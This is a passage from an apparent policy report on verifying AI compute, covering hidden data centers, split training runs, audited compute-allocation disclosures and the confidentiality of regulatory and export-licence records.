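| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 1.2 × 10^24 |

In the test behind the satellite estimate, a program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but nobody had tried to hide those data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could stay hidden if their owners tried hard enough. A site with 1,000 chips would often go unnoticed even if nobody tried to hide it, and within a year it could do enough computation to exceed the EU's threshold.

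A data center that draws a steady 10 MW stands out in an electricity company's records, but the same load could come from a smelter, a large hospital or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mining sites that the US government has identified. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that infrared images can reveal a site's heat, but that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. The verifier would still need to send inspectors to find out what the site is computing.

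*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, but only under demanding conditions. The site would be easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay the power cables can be tracked. Underground sites would be easier to maintain and probably easier to build unnoticed.

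### Large runs split into small jobs

A developer without a hidden site could rent chips and split a large run into jobs that each stay below the threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to bank customers splitting a large payment to avoid a report. They propose a check that uses records that cloud providers mostly already keep. The check assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that they verify customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to a regulator or to each other.

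The check works in two steps:

1. The provider compares each job's total compute, speed and bandwidth between servers with set limits. A job that exceeds any one of them counts as possible training.
2. The provider or regulator adds up a customer's possible training jobs, including those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged data. It flags the customer for inspection if the total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within about three years.

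For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs of 10^24 FLOP or more. A customer that runs twelve jobs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a row would reach a total of 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP and be flagged, although each job is far below the threshold. Disguising the jobs wouldn't help, because fake activity can only add to the compute and bandwidth that the provider sees.

The speed limit would trigger inspections of many innocent customers. Doing 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 10^18 FLOP per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,070 H100s. Anyone who rented that many would face an inspection, whatever they used them for. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect that few companies can afford frontier training. But the world has more than 20 million advanced chips, so customers with a thousand of them are probably common, and the regulator would need a quick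 way to clear these customers.

Seferis and Fist reason through the possible cases but don't test the method on real records. They concede that it would fail if developers learned to train a frontier model in separate jobs that exchange almost no data. The method also can't detect chips that a developer owns.

### Small sites below the registration limit

Rahman's study, from May 2026, examines what a developer could do with its own chips. The draft treaty would require registration only for groups of chips faster than 16 H100s. Rahman simulated training spread over many sites below that limit, connected by ordinary internet lines and running for up to two years:

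| Compute | Where that threshold applies | Sites | Hardware cost | Conventional run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty's ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column shows how much compute training wastes when the sites are small and the connections are slow. At 10^26 FLOP, the model is only as good as one trained conventionally with about a fifth of the compute. A FLOP count would therefore overstate the model's danger, but the model would still not be harmless.

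The estimate for 10^24 FLOP is the most reliable because it is about twice the size of the largest real run of this kind that Rahman cites, which used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The last row is about 200 times the size of that run. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and that all sites report on time.

Rahman recommends four countermeasures: a chip registry with location checks, whistleblower programs, short-notice inspections and a memory threshold for registration. Registration rules count only computing speed, but memory determines how large a model a small site can train. If sites also had to register above 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, training a model with 10^25 FLOP across unregistered sites would cost about 50 percent more and require roughly five times as many sites. Rahman advises against capping internet speeds, because that would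 burden everyone, and against monitoring traffic, because the sites would exchange too little data to stand out.

More sites also mean more people who could report the project. Suppose each site needs two workers, and each worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the project before it ends. With 4,706 sites, someone would almost certainly report it. With 34 sites, the chance is about 7 percent, and with two sites it is 0.4 percent.

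The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report violations of chip export rules. Rahman would extend such rewards to people who report unauthorized training, and expects them to work well against private developers but poorly against governments, because a program run by one country can't easily reach or protect insiders in another.

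## Reporting how a company divides its compute

Inspections, power meters and whistleblower rewards help find computation that a company hides. But a company can break a promise about compute without hiding any chips, by giving one team the computing hours it promised to another.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20 percent of the compute that the company had "secured to date". In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that its compute had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

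Outsiders couldn't settle the matter, because OpenAI had published neither its total compute nor the team's share. The wording would also have been hard to enforce. If a company has secured 100 million GPU-hours on the day of such a promise and then uses 400 million over four years, it owes the team 20 million hours, or 5 percent of what it uses. It could also make the team wait until the fourth year without breaking the promise.

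### What Anthropic's share filing shows

A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose more. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement reporting $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), serving customers cost $2.38 billion, or at most 27 percent of that total. The outlet estimates that free access to the company's Claude models cost up to another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The same calculation for a year earlier gave about half.

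The 66 percent is a remainder, so outsiders cannot tell what it includes. It could cover safety research and chips awaiting repair as well as training. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

These are also shares of spending, not GPU-hours. When demand exceeds its capacity, Anthropic buys short-term compute at a higher price per unit. If most of that compute went to customers, serving them took less than 27 percent of the hours.

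Investors can use these figures to work out whether Claude earns more than it costs to run, but finding out whether Anthropic has moved compute from making models more capable to making them safer requires a different kind of report.

### The proposal for verified disclosures

In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposed that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses and have an outside auditor check the report. They call this a verified compute allocation disclosure. Lifland (2026) argues for the idea in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, and Dean and Larsen (2026) work out a procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to begin "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

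The company starts by logging everything its chips do. Each entry has the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | User | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; links to the jobs and AI agents it started, and to any agent that started it |
| Customers' requests | Access key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the text feeds into training |
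| The company's own use of its models | Access key | The same, plus links to any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and a link to the work it monitors |

Dean and Larsen's sample database includes a job in which a user called mchen spends 96,000 GPU-hours running train.py on a dataset named web-mix-v9. Links between entries let an auditor trace a job back through the agents that started it. Some customers have contracts under which the company keeps none of their text, so the log has no transcripts for them. An auditor can see how many tokens these customers used but can't read them to check that the work was really a customer's.

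#### Converting chips to a common unit

Next, the company adds up the hours. A company may use several types of chip, and an hour on one type can provide more compute than an hour on another. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Dean and Larsen would convert all the hours to one unit, such as the H100-equivalent, but the choice of conversion ratio can change the result.

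Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but the H200 reads its memory about 1.43 times as fast. Arithmetic speed matters greatly in training, while memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text. If a company spends 10 million H100-hours on research and 10 million H200-hours on customers, research's share of its compute depends on how it converts the H200-hours to H100-hours. If it converts by arithmetic speed, research gets 50 percent. If it converts by memory speed, the customers' hours count as 14.3 million H100-hours, and research gets 41 percent.

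A company could honestly use either ratio, but one under a cap would be tempted to choose the second. Dean and Larsen want every report to include the ratios. A reader who also had the hours for each type of chip could then redo the calculation with other ratios. A regulator that sets a cap should specify the ratios in the rule.

#### Classifying the work

The company then uses both AI classifiers and people to sort its workloads into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. A workload counts as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on what models can do, even if it also improves safety. This includes training stronger models, experimenting on algorithms, generating and filtering training data, and the company's internal use of models for these purposes.

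Compute used to answer customers' requests normally falls outside this category. But if the company trains on the resulting text or a paraphrase of it, the compute that produced that text goes in a separate box.

#### Estimating idle time

Idle compute consists of spare chips, broken chips and new racks not yet in use. The company has to estimate it, and the estimate needs its own check, because 7 percent of Company A's 72 million GPU-hours a month is 5 million, enough to train a substantial model in secret.

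Idle chips also affect the percentages. A company that uses 20 of its 100 units of compute for capabilities work reports 20 percent. If it receives another 20 units and leaves them switched off, it reports 16.7 percent without having cut its capabilities work. A cap would be harder to game if it were set as a percentage of the compute in use.

#### Publishing the result

Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. It would contain the split, the conversion ratios, the method, an estimate of the error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used.

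Their invented example of a disclosure is in the first column of figures below. The second is the same company after it has moved compute away from capabilities research:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
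| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the capabilities total, which falls from 66 to 20 percent. The 66 percent matches the estimate for Anthropic, but the two numbers measure different things because Anthropic's remainder also covers idle chips and safety research.

In the blog post accompanying the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. They think this delay would most likely be too short to prevent disaster, and they would use it to put more durable rules in place.

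A cap on the percentage of compute used for research also lets a growing company increase its research compute. Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled in a year. If it had spent only 20 percent of its bill for the first half of 2026 on research, that would still have been about $1.8 billion, 50 percent more than the estimated $1.2 billion it spent on research in the first half of 2025. A regulator that wants to hold research compute steady would have to set the cap in GPU-hours or lower the percentage as companies grow.

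#### Auditing it

In Lifland's account, the auditor first confirms that the compute it can see was used as the company claims, and then looks for compute it can't see. Lifland considers the audit more important than publication because a regulator could act on a confidential report. A public report, however, would let competitors and voters see whether a company had slowed down as promised.

### Safety work that also makes models stronger

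Many experiments serve both safety and capabilities research. A team might train fifty small models to find out which data makes a model deceive its users, and learn from the same experiment which data makes models better at programming. The people who know which result mattered more are employees of the company.

Dean and Larsen concede that a precise definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They would count every mixed project as capabilities work. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it has labeled as something else.

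This makes cheating harder but burdens honest safety teams. The fifty models would count toward the same cap as the company's main training run, and a manager who has to save GPU-hours might well cancel them first. The 4 percent for other research in the example would also understate how much the company does for safety. OpenAI's pledge could look broken under this definition even if the company had kept it, because some of the team's work would probably have counted as capabilities research.

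*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published a few months earlier, proposes a rule meant to avoid classification altogether. The government would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, eventually perhaps 25 percent, on safety research whose code and results they publish. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor.

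The drawback is that researchers might then keep the company's best models and methods out of their safety experiments because publication would reveal them, which would make the results less useful. The group would start at about 5 percent, a share small enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

### Relabeled work and outside compute

Dean and Larsen list seven ways to attack the system, five of them aimed at the logging. They are particularly worried about the other two, classifying capabilities work as something else and using compute that belongs to others, because a company can slip into them without explicitly lying.

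The 30 published project descriptions offer some protection against relabeling. If 10 percent of the compute in the sampled category is mislabeled, a single report has a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If 2 percent is mislabeled, the chance is 45 percent. But somebody still has to recognize the mislabeling from a description the company writes. If a team reports only the deception result from its fifty models, its description is true but incomplete, so the auditor should compare the description with the code and datasets in the log. The sample also seems to leave out customers' requests, which make up half the compute in the slower example, so an auditor would need to sample those separately.

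A company can more easily use outside compute innocently. It can rent chips and leave them out of its log, but it can also buy training data that another firm generated with AI, or have a competitor's model do its research. In the last two cases, none of the company's own chips did the work, so its log could be complete and accurate without showing that work.

The earlier paper proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Dean and Larsen want each report to state explicitly that the company has done neither, so that an executive hiding a violation would have to lie rather than just leave it out.

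An auditor could also ask each compute supplier how many chip-hours it delivered and compare the answers with the log, which would expose any rented chips the log omits. Anthropic's filing names eight suppliers in its large compute deals and mentions others that it doesn't describe. Purchased data would appear in the accounts only as a payment to another company, so the auditor would have to ask what the payment was for.

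### The penalty for a false report

Both replies depend on the consequences for an executive who signs a false statement. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. They expect that a chief executive and board who could be punished for errors would order their own checks. They concede that executives might still lie, staff might conspire without their leaders' knowledge, and a company might satisfy the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose.

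*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, gives some reason to doubt the California route. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its own separate safety policy, and takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". This would be harder to do with a compute split, because auditors can check the numbers against logs and invoices but can check little in a policy statement.

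### The 6 percent estimate

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because a company falling behind under a cap would have strong reasons to exploit the procedure's weaknesses. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. The 6 percent figure is their judgment about an audit that no company had undergone when they published it, and they say they are not very confident in any single detail of the proposal.

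Even if it is right, its usefulness depends on the claim being checked. Suppose the error is 6 percentage points of the company's total compute. A company that reports 20 percent for capabilities could then be using 26 percent, nearly a third more. One that reports 15 percent, to meet a 15 percent cap, could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent over the limit. An auditor could still confirm a cut from 66 to 20 percent, but not a doubling of safety research from 4 to 8 percent, because the increase is smaller than the error.

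A pledge like OpenAI's falls between these cases. The audit would show if a team promised 20 percent had received 2 percent, but if the team had received 15 percent, the company could blame the difference on measurement.

### Whether to slow down now

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a different view of what such reports are for. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter to help develop the means to pace AI development. The institute responded that it thinks the automation of AI research does not yet justify slowing down. It would first have experts specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. The government would encourage a company to move compute and staff into serving customers, developing applications or making further automation safer only if the company crossed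 a threshold.

The institute was cautious partly because, as it noted, Anthropic's own tests suggested a faster trend in capabilities while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development* (2026). This weakens the argument that there is plenty of time to set thresholds, though one company's acceleration doesn't show that the dangers have arrived.

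Both sides would move compute to much the same uses, but they disagree about whether companies should start now or wait for a warning sign. Lifland allows for rules that take effect only under certain conditions but argues that such rules need verified disclosures too, because a company that crossed a threshold could otherwise continue the forbidden work on compute that nobody checks.

Lifland also objects to rules that delay only large training runs, because researchers would keep finding better methods while they waited and could use them all at once when a run was approved. A cap on all research compute would also slow the discovery of better methods.

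The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish how they divide their compute. It suggests technical categories such as pre-training, reinforcement learning, other research and commercial use of models. These are easier to tell apart than capabilities and safety work, so a company could start reporting them sooner. But a reader couldn't tell from them whether a reinforcement learning run had taught a model to write better code or to refuse dangerous requests.

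The institute would leave this reporting voluntary. It would have Congress protect whistleblowers and require companies to disclose information about their risk management, serious incidents and the principles they train their models to follow. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe commercial and geopolitical worries about publishing such information as manageable, though they would keep some breakthroughs private.

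They also list five tests for any new policy, including that it should not disadvantage more cautious companies. Voluntary reporting is hard to reconcile with that test because companies that published their compute split would reveal their priorities to competitors that published nothing.

### What the companies have done instead

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that on 30 November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei (2026) names five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing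 the frontier.

An outside auditor checking the 14-day wait would need much of the log that Dean and Larsen describe. If Anthropic finished a model on 1 December, the auditor would list the research jobs that AI agents started before 15 December and look up which model each agent was running. Lifland adds that the auditor would have to rule out unlogged compute, and research that customers did with the public version of a model and then passed back to the company. A report every two weeks would reveal a violation only after the wait was over, so the auditor would need continuous access to the log.

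According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a direct measure of progress that could help with pacing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A steady fall would show that models were improving, regardless of how the company had divided its compute. But the measure would not include gains from reinforcement learning, which happens after the base model is trained.

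Companies may also resist publishing the details. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report, including what was driving the speedup. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the information was commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are much weaker for withholding six percentages than for withholding a list of research methods, but they do apply to the project descriptions, conversion ratios and logs that an auditor would use to confirm those percentages.

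## Deciding what stays confidential, and from whom

A regulator has to decide what stays confidential field by field, and separately for each reader. For example, Company A's approval for a training run of up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP contains a decision date, which nobody could misuse, and a building address, which could help a saboteur. The regulator can publish the date and withhold the address from the public.

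### What each field reveals

| Field | A competitor learns | A hostile state learns | The public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | How large the next model may be and roughly what it costs | How far the country's developers have got | Whether the run needed approval |
| Dates | When to expect the model | When there will be weights worth stealing | Whether approval came before the run |
| Site | Who supplies the space and power | Where to attempt a break-in or an attack | Whose electricity the run uses |
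| Chip type | The company's costs and suppliers | Which hardware flaws to look for | Whether the chips were there legally |
| Model design | Methods to copy | The same methods | Very little |
| Customer | Whom to approach | Which firms work for the military | Whether suspect or favored firms got approval |
| Purpose | Product plans | Military and hacking projects | Whether the use fits the approval |

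Readers can also calculate a withheld field from the published ones. Doing 3 × 10^26 FLOP between 1 April and 30 September takes about 48,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, which would draw roughly 48 megawatts. A foreign intelligence agency with a list of the country's large data centers might then be able to guess the site. A competitor can estimate a model's size from the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If Company A publishes a total of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP and an engineer mentions 50 trillion training tokens in a talk, the model has about 870 billion active parameters.

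The American chip licenses that a congressional committee released in November show how much can be learned from a license's customer and amount. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips and got 75,000, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Alibaba's rivals now know how much computing it wanted and how much less it got, but the public can also ask why the Commerce Department treated the buyers so differently.

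The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, also said that two of the intended recipients in the customer field were fake companies, which US officials believed to be fronts for smuggling, and that the department had approved sales to them (Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*).

Dates matter for judging such decisions fairly. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, a former US official, Chris McGuire, calls it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the approved chips went to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. But Business Today reports that only Tencent, which accounted for 17 percent of the chips, was on the Pentagon's list when officials signed the licenses. The Pentagon formally added the other three companies in June.

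### Four kinds of secret

Commercial plans become less sensitive over time. A competitor would benefit from learning in April that Company A has started a training run, but most of that information is worthless once the model has been on sale for a year. Publishing rounded figures after a delay protects such plans well enough.

Customers' data stays sensitive, and it belongs to people who never agreed to an inspection. If a hospital sends patients' notes to a model, those notes will be as private in ten years as they are today. The best protection is to keep such data out of the allocation record, which needs only an account code, the number of tokens and a hash. An inspector who has to rerun the request can do so in a sealed room.

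A site's address and layout stay sensitive for as long as the building is in use, so delaying their publication doesn't help. Only the inspectors who have to go there need these details, and the regulator can publish only the country or region. This does little to protect the largest sites, since anyone can photograph them from a road or by satellite.

The government, rather than the company, decides who may know about military use, and it usually requires a security clearance. Cleared inspectors can still count the computing hours a defense project uses without learning what the project does.

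### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Best for | What readers can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded or banded figures | Commercial plans | Small differences, and totals over several records |
| Delayed release | Commercial plans | Anything in time to object |
| Separate versions for different readers | Sites and military use | Fields that only others see |
| Sealed review room on the company's site | Customers' data and model design | Anything that the agreed tests don't cover |
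| Commitments opened only on challenge | Large numbers of routine records | Records that the auditor doesn't pick |

Bands work best when their edges are legal thresholds. If runs above 10^26 FLOP need approval, readers can tell that Company A needed it from "between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP", but not from "between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26". Adding bands together gives imprecise totals. Five runs of between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP each could total anything from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26. Publishing only a total doesn't always hide the individual figures either, because readers can subtract the ones they know. If an agency published only the total of 272,000 chips it had approved for the four Chinese companies, and three of them announced their own numbers, anyone could work out the fourth.

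The November release, which covered approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, shows the problem with delay. In the three months to October, Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China, according to Business Today, and then stopped shipping. Critics of the sales saw the records only after shipments had stopped. A regulator that must delay a release should at least log a commitment to the record on the day of the decision, so that nobody can quietly alter the record before it is published.

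If different readers get different versions of a record, a company could show the regulator one figure and the inspector another. To prevent this, the company can commit to each field separately when the regulator makes its decision. Every reader can then check the fields they are allowed to see against the same published root. For the other fields, they have to trust whoever can see them.

In Cankaya's design for the sealed room, confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form, because somebody could keep an encrypted copy for years and read it after stealing the key. The room releases only answers in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand, so an inspector who notices something strange that the tests don't cover can't take the data away to study it.

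A company exposes the least when it opens commitments only on challenge. Suppose Company A logs 400 jobs in a month, and an auditor chooses 40 at random for it to open. The company reveals only a tenth of its records, but a single false record has a 90 percent chance of going undetected.

The rule must also specify what happens if the company refuses to open a record. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a state is hiding a violation if it refuses to cooperate. They suggest that a treaty could also make the refusal a violation. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure in which each unexplained mismatch leads to more disclosure, until they can tell an error from cheating. Without such a procedure, a company could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, or a verifier could treat genuine malfunctions as breaches.

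### What the law protects

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, on confidentiality, has applied since 2 August 2025. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as inspections, court proceedings, national security interests and classified information. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission and member states can share confidential information with foreign regulators under agreements that protect it.

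If the regulator has met its duty to delete Company A's hardware estimate, it can't show an auditor three years later what the official relied on. The regulator should therefore keep the file's hash in the log and require the company to keep the file. The auditor can then ask the company for the file and use the hash to confirm that it is the same one.

Critics think Article 78 favors companies. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the Act doesn't define "strictly necessary", while a company can often block access to information just by saying it is confidential. The missing definition is a real problem, because a company that wants to stall could argue for months about what is necessary. But the article itself gives companies no right to refuse a request. It limits what authorities can ask for and what they can do with the answers.

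Margoni and King (2026) describe the Act's disclosure rules for general-purpose models as a tiered system. Authorities can ask for technical documentation, which includes the training compute. Companies that build on the model get less information, and the public gets a summary of the training content. A company that modifies the model may therefore never see the compute total that the one-third rule depends on.

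California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish under it where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing what is protected, and keep the original for five years. The clause doesn't specify who may ask to see the original. It also doesn't require a hash, so nobody could later prove that the developer had kept the unaltered original.

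SB 53 also exempts three kinds of report from the state's public records law: reports of serious incidents, companies' assessments of risks from their internal use of models, and whistleblower reports. From 2027 the state will publish anonymized summaries of the incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) writes that the law trusts companies to manage and disclose risks while government bodies verify their claims, and that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Officials can hardly verify those claims from the redacted text alone.

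The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires the government to withhold export licenses, license applications, decisions and evidence from investigations unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. The chairman or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can request any of this information, but the committee may publish what companies submitted in confidence only if the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest.

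In December 2025 two senior Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, demanded the records on sales of H200 chips to China, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power* (2025). Eleven months later, a committee with a Republican majority approved their release, with Meeks's support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls it the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the export control act.

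The U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (August 2025) requires the commerce secretary to send two committees a yearly report on license applications. For each application, the report must give the applicant, the item, the end user and its location, an estimated value, the decision and the submission date. It must also give the date, place and result of any checks on how buyers used the goods. The public may see only the aggregate statistics.

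The law is narrower than its name suggests. Congress could already have requested everything the law gives it, as the law firm Akin notes in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. The law covers only buyers that are on one of two Commerce Department lists and are in a country under a US arms embargo. Being on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies isn't enough, so the annual report could leave out a buyer like Tencent. The report must also give a value in dollars, but not the number of chips.

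### Military exemptions

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer apparently doesn't have to assess dangers that arise from it. Neither exemption depends on the amount of compute, but both matter for compute accounting because the same chips can run a defense ministry's work one day and a commercial project the next.

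Suppose Company A tells an inspector that 30 percent of its 72 million GPU-hours in a month went to secret defense work. At 40 percent utilization, those 21.6 million hours could supply about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the inspector cannot check the claim, the company could hide a training run three times the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold every month.

A narrower exemption would keep the purpose secret but still require the compute hours to be counted. An inspector with a clearance would confirm that a contract exists, that the ministry ordered that amount of compute, and that the jobs ran on the chips set aside for it. Article 78 of the AI Act has a similar rule for some systems that police and immigration authorities develop. The technical documents stay on the authority's premises, and only supervisors with the right clearance can read them. Relying on cleared inspectors wouldn't work between rival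 states, because neither would clear the other's. Cankaya's system is meant for that case, and it would need to be especially robust if the rules had no military exemption.

### What arms control has tested

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty for decades. They want to know whether an object is a warhead, but the host can't let them learn how it works.

Managed access is the simpler solution. The host lets inspectors in but controls what they see. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, the host could put covers over the warheads on a missile, and inspectors counted the covered shapes. Inspectors could use a radiation detector to test objects the host declared non-nuclear. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before the inspections stopped in 2020. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules for short-notice inspections. The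 host may cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random, though no country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The convention also produced a model for confidentiality law. *22 USC 6744* bars the U.S. government from releasing companies' confidential business information in response to freedom of information requests. One exception allows disclosure to the convention's Technical Secretariat, which carries out the inspections, so inspectors can see chemical companies' secrets that the public and competitors cannot.

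A more ambitious method is an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, a computer inside a sealed box analyzes it, and the box shows only a green or a red light. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such a system to test whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. The box kept the measurements hidden because an expert could infer the weapon's design from them. Prototypes worked, but no treaty used them.

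Neither side could trust electronics the other had built. The host could hide a switch in the box that turned the light green, and the inspectors could make the box secretly store the measurements. Each side wanted to examine the box before use and didn't want the other to touch it afterward. Letting inspectors pick one of several identical boxes at random, and take another apart, reduces the risk. But taking a chip apart helps only if someone can understand everything in it, which is much harder for an H100, with 80 billion transistors, than for the 6502, a processor from 1975 with a few thousand. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a detector around the 6502, partly because nobody in the 1970s would have had a reason to sabotage it.

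Compute inspectors can already use managed access by choosing racks at random and counting the chips in a hall where the company has covered its screens and cabling labels. The sealed room corresponds to the information barrier and has the same weakness, which Cankaya tries to avoid by having each side check the results on its own computers. This is harder than showing a green light for plutonium, because the room has to run AI models, not just take a few measurements.

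### Openness against secrecy

The case for openness is that secrecy protects officials as well as companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licenses, boasted in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* that it had granted only 16 new licenses to companies on its Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025. That count left out buyers not on the list and the number of chips each license covered. By May 2026 the agency had approved the nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. Mast's committee found the suspected fronts because it could read the names, which a public statistic would not have included. Secrecy also makes favoritism easy to deny, because a company that was refused a license cannot compare its case with those that were approved.

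Defenders of secrecy can answer that a regulator can publish a withheld record later, but it can't recall an address or a list of chips that a hostile agency has copied. If the regulator publishes the names of suspected fronts, smugglers will know which of their companies to abandon, and the 2025 law keeps anything that could jeopardize an investigation out of the annual report. Companies that expect their applications to be published will also write vaguer ones, so the regulator will know less. And if the public learns in April that Company A has started a very large run, its rivals may hurry to start theirs.

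The arguments for publishing and for withholding mostly concern different fields of the record. The buyer's name, the amount, the date and the decision exposed the problems with the American licenses, and none of them would help a saboteur much. A saboteur would want the address, the hardware and the model's design, but journalists can spot favoritism without them. The main conflict is over amounts and customers, which also help competitors. Delaying their publication for some months after the decision seems a reasonable way to protect commercial privacy, but delaying it indefinitely doesn't. The discovery of two suspected smuggling fronts matters much more than Alibaba's embarrassment over its failed request.

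Suspected fronts are the exception. A regulator should refuse the license and tell investigators before it tells the public.

### One approval in three versions

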